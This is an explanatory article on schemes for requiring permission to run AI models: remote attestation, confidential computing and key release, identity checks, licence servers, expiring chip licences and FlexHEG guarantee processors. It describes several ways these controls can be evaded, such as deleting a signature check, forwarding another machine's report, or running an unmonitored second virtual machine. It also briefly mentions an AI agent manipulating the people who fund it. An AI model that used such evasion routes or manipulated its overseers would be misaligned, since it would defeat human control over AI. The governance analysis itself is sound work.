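# Requiring permission to run AI models: hardware attestation, identity checks and cloud controls

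## What it means to need permission to run a model

A permission requirement for an artificial intelligence (AI) model allows the model to produce output only after some party has approved the hardware, the user or the request. Some of these requirements are commercial products or legal rules, and others are designs for chips that nobody has yet built. They concern the use of models after training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the best-known legal thresholds for singling out AI models by computing power, such as the European Union's line at 10^25 arithmetic operations, count only the computation used in training.

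A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine which output follows from a given input. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly over a huge stock of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the running of the finished model. A computer combines a user's question with the weights to produce an answer, and the weights don't change. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so anyone who obtains a copy and has enough hardware can run the model.

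Developers differ in what they do with that file. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests). If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their training data and code. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

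Developers who publish a model's weights cannot later withdraw access or moderate what people do with the model, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in 2024. Its example was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party who could take the file down.

### Where a model runs, and who can refuse

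A model can run on its developer's servers, on machines that the user rents from a cloud company, or on the user's own computer.

When a model runs on the developer's servers, users send text and get text back but never receive the weights. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the host monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a customer, or retire the model. A host can also refuse everyone at once, as happened with two models in June 2026 under the order described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

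When a customer loads an open-weight model onto rented cloud chips, the model's developer has no part in the transaction, but the cloud company does. It has an account and payment record for the customer, knows how many chips the customer is using, and can close the account. This matters most for big models and heavy use, which, as NTIA observed, are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

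On a home computer there is no such third party, and home computers now run fairly large models. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2026) consider a model with 70 billion weights, compressed to about 38 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word), the machine must read roughly the whole file from memory. A high-end Apple laptop chip reads 400 gigabytes a second, so it can produce 10 to 11 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than that. Models that do fit keep working if the vendor's systems fail, which Vinjam and Narukulla count as an advantage, but this independence also makes it hard for anyone else to refuse permission to run them.

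### Digital signatures

Most of the schemes rely on digital signatures. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing combines a message with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. A valid signature therefore shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since.

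A valid signature doesn't establish that a message is true, and a signature check can't stop someone who is able to skip it. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) considers a downloadable model inside a program that runs it only when a request comes with a valid signature from the owner. Someone who has the file can find the line that checks the signature, delete it, and recover the original model.

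### The three conditions

Permission to run a model may depend on the machine. In remote attestation, hardware sends a distant party a signed statement that identifies the device and the software it has loaded. Many video game players have already encountered it. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that Microsoft's servers would verify certain security settings on players' PCs, because cheats could spoof a check run on the PC itself. For AI, the parts exist but few people use them together. Ansari found that cloud companies sell machines capable of attestation, but none of the four large AI services in the survey offered attested inference through its ordinary API.

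A permission requirement may apply to the person using the model. An identity check verifies who a user is, usually by matching a government document to a live photograph. A know-your-customer rule, a term from banking, is a law that requires a business to establish who its customers are before serving them. Weaker versions are common. All four services that Ansari surveyed tie requests to an authenticated account, which may mean little more than an email address and a payment card. Anthropic's privacy policy also provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances.

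Remote permission means that a distant party must approve use of the model, either each time or at intervals. In its most familiar form, the model runs only on someone else's servers, so every request is also a request for permission. The other form lets the model run locally, provided that it first gets approval from a licence server. In the scheme that Cheng and colleagues propose, the user's machine computes a short fingerprint of the question and sends it to the model's owner. If the owner approves, they return a token computed with their secret key and valid only for that question. The model needs the token to answer at full quality and gives a degraded answer without it. To stop users from deleting the token check, Cheng and colleagues want to build it into the model's own calculations, and they expect a full solution to take years of research.

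The licence can also be stored on the chip and cover whatever the chip runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such an operating licence, in which the chip holds a signed certificate that an authority renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or halts. The survey also cites earlier work that called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

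### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Schemes often combine these conditions, and it is hard to tell much from a scheme's name about how it would treat a user. It is more useful to ask who does the checking, what they check, whom they refuse, and what happens if they don't respond.

For example, Google Cloud sells a product that runs Google's Gemini model on the customer's own premises. Google uses an attestation service from the chip maker Intel to help check that the approved software environment is running on a certified configuration (a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips), and the model will not run on anything else. The weights sit inside a trusted execution environment, which shields memory and code from the machine's owner and operator. If the connection to Google drops for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns.

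A check can cover less than its name suggests. Ordinary attestation certifies the software installed on a device but, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes, does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. An identity check establishes a person's name but not their intentions.

A permission system can also limit use instead of blocking it. A chip without a valid licence might run slowly, for example. Under Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), players whose machines fail attestation can still play, but in separate matching pools.

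For an honest user, what may matter most is what happens when the model cannot reach the permission server. Connections drop, servers fail and companies close. A model that stops when it loses contact turns every outage into a refusal, while one that keeps running lets anyone avoid the check by disconnecting. A grace period is a compromise that lets the model run for a limited time without contact. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), which deals with AI on devices such as drones and heart monitors, argues that the rules should specify what a disconnected device may keep doing, because interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. It adds that revoking a device's permission cuts off future keys and updates but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted.

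### One laptop under each condition

When no permission is required, someone whose laptop has enough memory for the 38-gigabyte model described above can download the file and open it in a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. Nobody checks or approves anything, and she can turn off the wifi before she types her first question.

Suppose instead that the owner of the model publishes the weights in encrypted form and sends the key only to laptops that pass attestation, which is close to what Vinjam and Narukulla propose. The owner's server now checks her processor and software, and does not need her name. It would refuse her the key if she had an old processor or a modified operating system, even if her plans were harmless. If the server is down on the first day, she cannot start. After that, depending on the design, her laptop may keep the key for good or may have to attest again every week.

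With an identity check, the download site requires a passport and a live photograph once, before a user downloads the model. It refuses anyone who lacks an accepted document or is on a blocklist. After the download, the model can run on any laptop, even if the site shuts down. The user can also give a copy to someone else, who can run it without being checked.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a user's laptop just sends her prompts and displays the replies. The developer can refuse her because of who she is or what she has asked, and she can't use the model when the servers are down. If the weights are on her disk but need a fresh token from a licence server, her questions can stay on the laptop. The model stops working when she has no signal, such as on a train, unless the designer has allowed a grace period, and the model's owner can stop issuing tokens to her at any time.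 Because she has the file, she can also try to remove the licence check.

None of these arrangements restricts a model whose unencrypted weights are already public, because a laptop can run it without contacting anyone. A rule covering such models would have to be enforced through the chip.

### What supporters want to prevent, and who holds which view

Supporters are mostly concerned about the use of AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons, scams and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues report, from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools in their cyber operations. Several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The use of AI for fraud, other scams and blackmail is well documented, but systematic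 figures on its extent are scarce.

The fourth worry, that rivals will copy models, differs from the others because it harms the developer first. A rival can steal the weights or use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Bengio and colleagues cite work that did this with as few as 1,000 examples. The requests used for distillation can look ordinary, so a filter for dangerous questions may miss them, which shifts attention to who holds the account.

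Some supporters want chip licences and customer checks mainly as a way to halt the training of dangerous systems. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that could verify which model an operator is running and with what safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies similar tools for treaties between states, but covers only installations of thousands of chips. On the open side, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restriction pushes use into places where nobody can see it, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* treats downloadable models as a vital part of a healthy industry. Companies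 are also divided. Toh and Jain put Anthropic and OpenAI on the closed side and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models) on the open side, although OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025.

| View | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| AI chips should need a licence that an authority can withhold | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Hardware should be able to prove which model is running, and under what safeguards | *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*; Baker and colleagues, for very large installations and with guards against abuse |
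| The more capable the model, the more its host should know about the user | Toh and Jain |
| Cloud companies should check their customers and keep records | Egan and Heim, and Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari extends from training to inference |
| Owners should be able to distribute a model and still approve each use | Cheng and colleagues |
| Government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair process set out in statute | Anthropic |
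| Weights should circulate, with attestation in the hardware as the safeguard | Gomes |
| Open-weight models are vital for users who need to adapt a model themselves | Brookings |

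## How remote attestation works and what it proves

Remote attestation predates its use for AI, and in January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a common architecture for it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) divides the work among three roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to send the device a file. If a laptop must pass attestation before it receives the key to a model, the laptop is the attester, and the model owner's server may be both verifier and relying party.

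When different parties hold these roles, the verdict can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device gets a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The choice matters when the verifier is offline, because a device that already has a recent signed verdict may still be able to use it.

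### From the factory to the signed report

The process starts with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) explains that the chip uses this key to certify other keys, which sign its reports. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine device. Anyone with the manufacturer's own public key can check the chain of signatures from a report back to the manufacturer.

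The next step is measurement, which here means computing a hash. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives an entirely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The chip holds a register R that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend it, using the rule

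R = H(R, H(component))

where the R on the right is the old value. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. As Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, point out, the function works in only one direction, so nobody can take a measurement back out.

Each piece of software must have its hash recorded in the register before it runs. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a computer that starts from code in read-only memory. That code measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and then hands over control. The bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can then measure applications. A tampered kernel could report false measurements of whatever loads after it, but the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's own hash by the time it runs. Nothing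 runs before the read-only code to measure it, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The chip signs the nonce together with the register value. The verifier then checks the signature, the certificate chain and the nonce, and compares the register value with a list of approved values. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after receiving the request, but not when the measurements were taken. They may be a month old if the server has been running that long.

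### A worked example

Suppose a model's owner has approved four components, which load in the order shown below. A customer's machine has the same firmware, operating system and weights, but the customer has edited the program that runs the model so that it no longer keeps a usage log. The hashes here are invented and have four characters each, whereas those from the widely used function SHA-256 have 64. The register starts at 0000.

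| Component | Approved machine: hash | Approved machine: register | Customer's machine: hash | Customer's machine: register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41c7 | 6b3d | 41c7 | 6b3d |
| Operating system | 9e02 | e190 | 9e02 | e190 |
| Program that runs the model | d5b8 | 28cf | 3c61 | 95a4 |
| Weights | 07fa | b74e | 07fa | 1fd2 |

The two machines have identical weights, but their last register values differ because H(95a4, 07fa) is not the same as H(28cf, 07fa). The verifier sends the nonce 5520, and the customer's chip returns a signed report containing 5520 and 1fd2. The chip is genuine and the signature is valid, but the check fails because the approved value is b74e.

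If the customer changes 1fd2 to b74e in the report, the signature no longer matches. A report saved before the edit contains the wrong nonce. Loading more software changes the register's value, and with four-character hashes the customer could soon find, by trial and error, an extra component that changed it to b74e. With 64-character hashes, no computer could finish the search. The customer can still defeat the check as described so far by forwarding the verifier's request to an unaltered machine elsewhere and presenting that machine's report as their own. The way the owner delivers the key, described below, prevents this.

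A harmless change, such as a security patch, also makes the machine fail attestation until somebody adds the new register value to the approved list.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a similar test on an emulated security chip. An unaltered machine with a fresh nonce passed. The check failed when Sokolov put a different value into the register reserved for the model, and again when he replayed an old report. Because the chip was emulated and a made-up value stood in for the model's hash, the experiment tested the logic of the scheme, not the strength of any product.

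### Keeping the machine's operator out

Measurement alone would not keep weights secret. Cloud servers run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and in a standard set-up the hypervisor can read the memory of all of them. A trusted execution environment prevents this by having the processor encrypt the protected memory with a key that it generates itself and no software can read. The operator still supplies the memory, disk and power, but sees only encrypted data.

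According to Gloria Z, early versions such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP instead protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which has its own operating system and so can run ordinary programs.

Large models also need accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory the main processor does not control. Nvidia's H100 GPU therefore has a confidential mode, in which it exchanges only encrypted data with the main processor. The GPU has its own identity key and produces its own report, so a full check involves two reports. In the arrangement Intel documents, Intel's service can verify the virtual machine while Nvidia's verifies the GPU.

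### Turning a report into a condition

An attestation report only provides information about a machine. A model's owner can require a machine to pass attestation before it runs the model by sending the key to the encrypted weights only to machines that pass, as in the earlier laptop example. Birkholz and colleagues list this among the standard uses of attestation, with the example of a manufacturer that wants to hide its model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves".

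Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a customer runs another company's model on their own premises. The model provider prepares and signs the contents of a virtual machine, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the measurements it will accept. The customer starts the virtual machine. Software inside it gathers evidence from the processor and the GPU, together with the verifier's nonce, and the verifier compares that evidence with the policy. The verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and any GPU that is not in the approved state. A key service then confirms the requester's identity and sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

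Forwarding another machine's report fails if only the machine that produced the report can decrypt the released key. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, the report includes a public key belonging to the attested machine, and Microsoft's key service uses that public key to encrypt the key it releases. A customer who forwarded another machine's report would receive an encrypted key that only the other machine could decrypt.

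Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* calls for these systems to "fail closed", meaning that they release no key if there is any mismatch. This is the safe choice for the model's owner, but it means that ordinary faults can lock out customers. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may fail because of one mismatched measurement. The fix is to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again; rebooting from inside doesn't help. Under a strict key-release policy, a customer with that fault would be unable to use the model until someone found the fix.

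A key released at start-up is also hard to take back. To be able to withdraw permission later, an owner needs another mechanism, such as repeated attestation or the 30-minute disconnection limit on Google's on-premises Gemini.

### Who has to satisfy whom

In Nvidia's sequence, the company that owns the model checks the customer's machine, but users can also use attestation to check a company's server. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, supplies a program that runs on the customer's machine and checks the server before sending anything to it. The program checks the processor's evidence against AMD's certificates, sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and compares the results with a policy. If the results comply, it encrypts the prompt using a key that the attested server holds, so the machines that relay the prompt can't read it. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil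 have designed private AI services that work similarly.

The cryptography is the same in both directions, but they differ in who writes the list of approved software and who loses out when the software doesn't match it. If a company checks a user's device, the company decides what the user may change on their own machine without losing access to the model. The design also has to treat the machine's owner as a possible attacker. Birkholz and colleagues state that in many cases the owner must not be able to modify or extract the keys that sign the reports. Proposals for chips that run only licensed work go further and may put a government in the company's place.

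When a user checks a company's server, the hardware shuts out the company's own administrators, and the company doesn't get the user's data if the check fails. This gives the user some power, but only if someone outside the company can find out what the approved software does. A matching hash is of little use to a user who doesn't know what the program does with prompts. Gloria Z therefore argues that companies must also publish logs of their software releases or open the code to audit. The same applies to the checking program, which Cohere, for example, supplies itself.

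Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a deployment in which the model provider has no access to the customer's stored data and the customer has no access to the unencrypted weights. Third parties can also request attestation reports. Gloria Z suggests that a treaty inspector could use them to check all of a company's deployments without seeing any user's data, and that the same method could show whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance.

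### What a valid report leaves open

Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes what the main Intel systems provide as a "certificate showing that something came from software with a certain hash". The certificate does not cover what anyone does with the output. A hospital and a gang of fraudsters running the same approved software on the same approved chips would both pass. An authority could narrow this gap by approving only software that includes a filter for dangerous requests. Attestation would then show that the filter was in place, but the protection would depend on how well the filter worked.

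Approved software can also have bugs. Nvidia lists vulnerable code, an application that logs prompts, a malicious virtual machine supplied by the model provider, and physical attack among the things its design does not protect against. Settings are another weak point, because a program with an approved hash can behave differently depending on the options it starts with. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's system.

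The attestation report may not cover the model's weights. Standard boot measurements cover firmware and the operating system. The GPU's report appears to cover the driver and the card's firmware, according to a developer who read Nvidia's code and wrote on the company's forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The weights usually arrive later as a separate download. Sokolov calls measuring the model "an engineering commitment not all deployments make today".

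Several designs fill the gap. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a measured start-up program compares the downloaded weights with expected hashes before letting the model load. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has the machine hash the weights once at start-up and include the result in every later report, so it does not have to reread the whole file for each request. In *PAL\*M* (2026), by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the protected environment measures the specific operation requested, such as answering one query with one model. The timing of the hash also matters, because operators often compress a model after loading it, and a hash taken before compression does not describe the numbers that produce the answers. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues hash the model before and after compression and publish a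 signed record linking the two. Later reports can then tie a user's answer to a model with a known safety test score.

A regulator needs the measurement to know which model a machine is running. An owner who releases a decryption key has less need of it, because they already know which file the key opens.

Even a complete report describes only one environment. Gloria Z notes that the operator of an attested virtual machine could start a second one on the same hardware to run a different model without monitoring, and the first machine's report would not change. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, hiding 1% of the capacity would yield about 10^24 operations in roughly 100 days. That number of operations is the stricter limit on training in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Attestation can therefore show that approved work took place, but ruling out other work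 requires further evidence, such as power readings or network traffic.

Finally, users of attestation have to trust the manufacturer and the verifier. Anyone who obtains a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any measurements without having the chip. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes how the company publishes the approved measurements for its own GPUs and runs the online service that compares reports with them. Customers can run a verifier locally, but they still depend on Nvidia's approved measurements. The online service also collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity, which gives Nvidia a record of who is checking what. Intel's arrangement splits the work between two verifiers, but each company's service still checks its own hardware. Attestation can still be useful, since a user who already relies on Nvidia to build the chip may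 not mind relying on it for the certificates, but two rival governments might.

### What it costs in speed

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, running a model inside a trusted execution environment slowed it by 1% to 40%. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found that an H100 lost 4–8% of its throughput, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found larger losses when they tested two models on one H100 rented from Google's cloud. The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, and total throughput fell by about 15% and 17%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower throughput measured in confidential mode.) The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

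Differences in configuration seem to explain much of the disagreement among earlier results. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested Nvidia's newer B200 and traced the slowdown to communication between chips. Computation on the GPU hardly slowed. Confidential mode adds about 12 millionths of a second each time the main processor sends the GPU a task. One step of text generation in their test program involved about 181 such tasks, and confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the tasks into a single submission, the increase shrank to 4%. Real models lost 1–3% of their speed on well-configured systems, while standard software lost 30–40% in the worst cases. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they did not measure the time that attestation and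 start-up take. Their explanation is still specific enough for others to check.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then provides a mathematical proof with each answer that those weights produced it from the prompt. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, and anyone can check it later.

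These proofs have been very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion weights. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, took 104 seconds on ordinary processors. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that the method slowed inference by several orders of magnitude.

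By November that was out of date. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as the model takes to compute it. For a model with 32 billion weights and 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and Solberg estimates that a request of that size costs 6.4 cents. The model has to run in whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour somewhat. Its first choice of next token matches the original model's 86.3% of the time. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so each one leaks a little about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open-weight models and auditors.

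FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is aimed at commercial AI services, needs about 32 bytes of stored data per weight, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model of that size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* uses less computation. The operator commits to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12 milliseconds to check.

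Faster proofs would help a customer or inspector who wants to know which model a server used, but they couldn't replace key release. Whoever computes the proof needs the weights in usable form, and the proof arrives after the model has run. To stop a machine's owner from running a model without permission, somebody has to withhold something the machine needs, such as the decryption key.

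## The case for chips that run only licensed work

A model's owner can withhold its decryption key, but this controls only that model. Some researchers instead want chips that do not compute without a permit, whatever model is loaded on them. Such a rule could also apply to models whose weights are already public.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for hardware that runs only code carrying a mathematical proof that it meets specified requirements. In January 2024 two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, described chip licences in separate reports. The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which encloses each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. David Dalrymple developed the original concept. An early memo about it appeared on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua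 Bengio under the title *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included chip controls in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, an Executive Council could disable chips remotely if it could not verify that their owners were complying.

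### Why supporters start with chips

Data and algorithms can be copied, but chips have to be manufactured, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that very few companies are involved. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML and a few others supply the machinery. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a rule for those chips alone would hardly affect other electronics. Governments could also count them. A small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require record-keeping, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025).

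Supporters want chips to enforce the licensing requirement because ordinary penalties come only after a violation. The FlexHEG memo argues that this may be too late if the harm is catastrophic. Some groups, such as terrorists, may not care about punishment, and powerful states can resist it.

Hardware could also let companies and governments prove they are following the rules without showing their secrets to inspectors. In the FlexHEG design, each chip issues signed receipts for the operations it has contributed to a result. The devices add up the receipts and certify only that the total is below the limit. An inspector would learn that a developer had kept to the rule, but nothing about the model or its data. The devices have to keep a separate tally for every chip because work passes back and forth between chips. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which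 does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000.

A government that could switch off smuggled chips might also let companies sell to more countries, although O'Gara and colleagues think it would need extremely high confidence before it relaxed existing export controls.

### How an expiring licence works

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) turned the licence idea into a design simple enough for an update to a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Each licence is a small file that states its serial number, which chip it is for, and how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal timer) it allows. The regulator signs the file, and the firmware contains the public key for checking the signature.

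When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a licence. It verifies the signature, so that the owner cannot forge a licence, and confirms that the licence was issued for that chip, so that it cannot unlock others. The licence's serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, which prevents reuse. The chip then records the number, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. At zero it stops until it finds another valid licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

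The licence expires because a thief could keep a stolen chip offline, where it might never receive an order to stop. Chips with locked functions have been sold before. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock features of processors they already have.

An owner with the right equipment might be able to attack the one place where the firmware checks the licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block starts with an allowance of zero operations whenever the chip powers on. It generates a nonce, which the owner passes to the licensing authority, and the authority returns a licence valid only for that nonce. If the licence's signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. Each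 block also performs a small task essential to the chip, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance reaches zero.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The blocks hold only a public key, so the chip contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

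### What a compute cap does to running

Most of these licences limit how many operations a chip can perform. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, does about 2.6 × 10^21 in 30 days. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold takes about 39,000 chip-months at full speed, for example 13,000 chips for three months, and more in practice because chips run below peak speed. A regulator could prevent such training by refusing licences to a few large clusters.

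Running a model takes far less computation than training one. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^11 per token. At that rate, one chip could generate about 13 billion tokens in a month, or 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Even if delays in reading memory cut that by nine tenths, 1.3 million answers would be plenty for a gang of fraudsters. A licence that limited a user to 1,000 answers a month would have to expire after 200 seconds at full speed, which would make the chip useless for almost anything else.

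A cap on computation therefore limits training models far more than running them, as some supporters intend. MIRI's draft treaty targets large-scale training, and its notes accept that there are legitimate reasons to keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also from MIRI, describes groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could send out answers but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

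An authority could control who runs a model only by refusing some chip owners a licence altogether or by having the chips check what they run.

### A second processor that checks the work

FlexHEG is designed for the second kind of control. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, a small computer whose design would ideally be published so that anyone could check it for hidden flaws. The processor can log the chip's work, encrypt outgoing data, and block operations that break a rule. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that it could also recompute a random sample of the chip's results to catch false reports.

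The enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. If its sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

The FlexHEG design leaves open who sets the rules. The owner might control the device alone and use it only to prove claims to other people, such as which model a server has been running. An owner might also make a binding commitment by setting a rule that they cannot cancel before a set date. A government might require every device to hold a licence it has issued. In the most international version, devices accept a new rule only if enough states have signed it. The guarantee processor counts valid signatures from different authorised signers and installs the update once there are enough. Owners could not keep the old rules by ignoring updates, because the device would stop working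 after too long without one, for instance three months.

### Approval for a particular model

With a guarantee processor in place, an authority could approve individual workloads by signing a description of each one, such as one model running with one set of safeguards. The device would check for that signature before starting the workload. Aarne and Petrie mention chips that run only particular models with their protections against misuse switched on. If a user altered an approved model's weights, the altered model would no longer be approved.

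*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how chips that run only licensed work could become normal. Authorities would sign the most popular models as safe, and every device could then run them permanently, even without a current licence. Most chips used for inference might never need a licence, and only people who wanted to do other work would have to apply for one. Because the permission is permanent, however, nobody could withdraw approval from a model that later proved dangerous.

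Like an attestation report, this kind of approval doesn't cover what people do with the output. The FlexHEG paper acknowledges that searching a program for security flaws is the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. It also notes that a developer could split a large system into several smaller networks, each within the limits, and that a chip running one of them would have no simple way to detect the others.

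In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) use licences to control AI agents already in service. In each period, people who benefit from an agent contribute to keep it running, and people it harms contribute to stop it. The scheme adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum, which favours large numbers of people over large amounts of money. Five supporters who give 4 each score (5 × 2)^2 = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 scores 36. If supporters lead by a wide enough margin, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computation, up to a safety ceiling that contributors cannot raise. Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. They regard the risk that an agent manipulates contributors as the main unsolved problem.

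### Weights that open only on named devices

Another way to control how a model is used is to ensure its weights never leave controlled hardware in readable form. Before a model leaves one FlexHEG device, the guarantee processor encrypts it so only the receiving device can open it. The receiving device can also enforce conditions, such as keeping a filter for dangerous requests switched on. A customer in another country could then use the model privately, while its developer could be confident the customer had not copied it or removed the filter.

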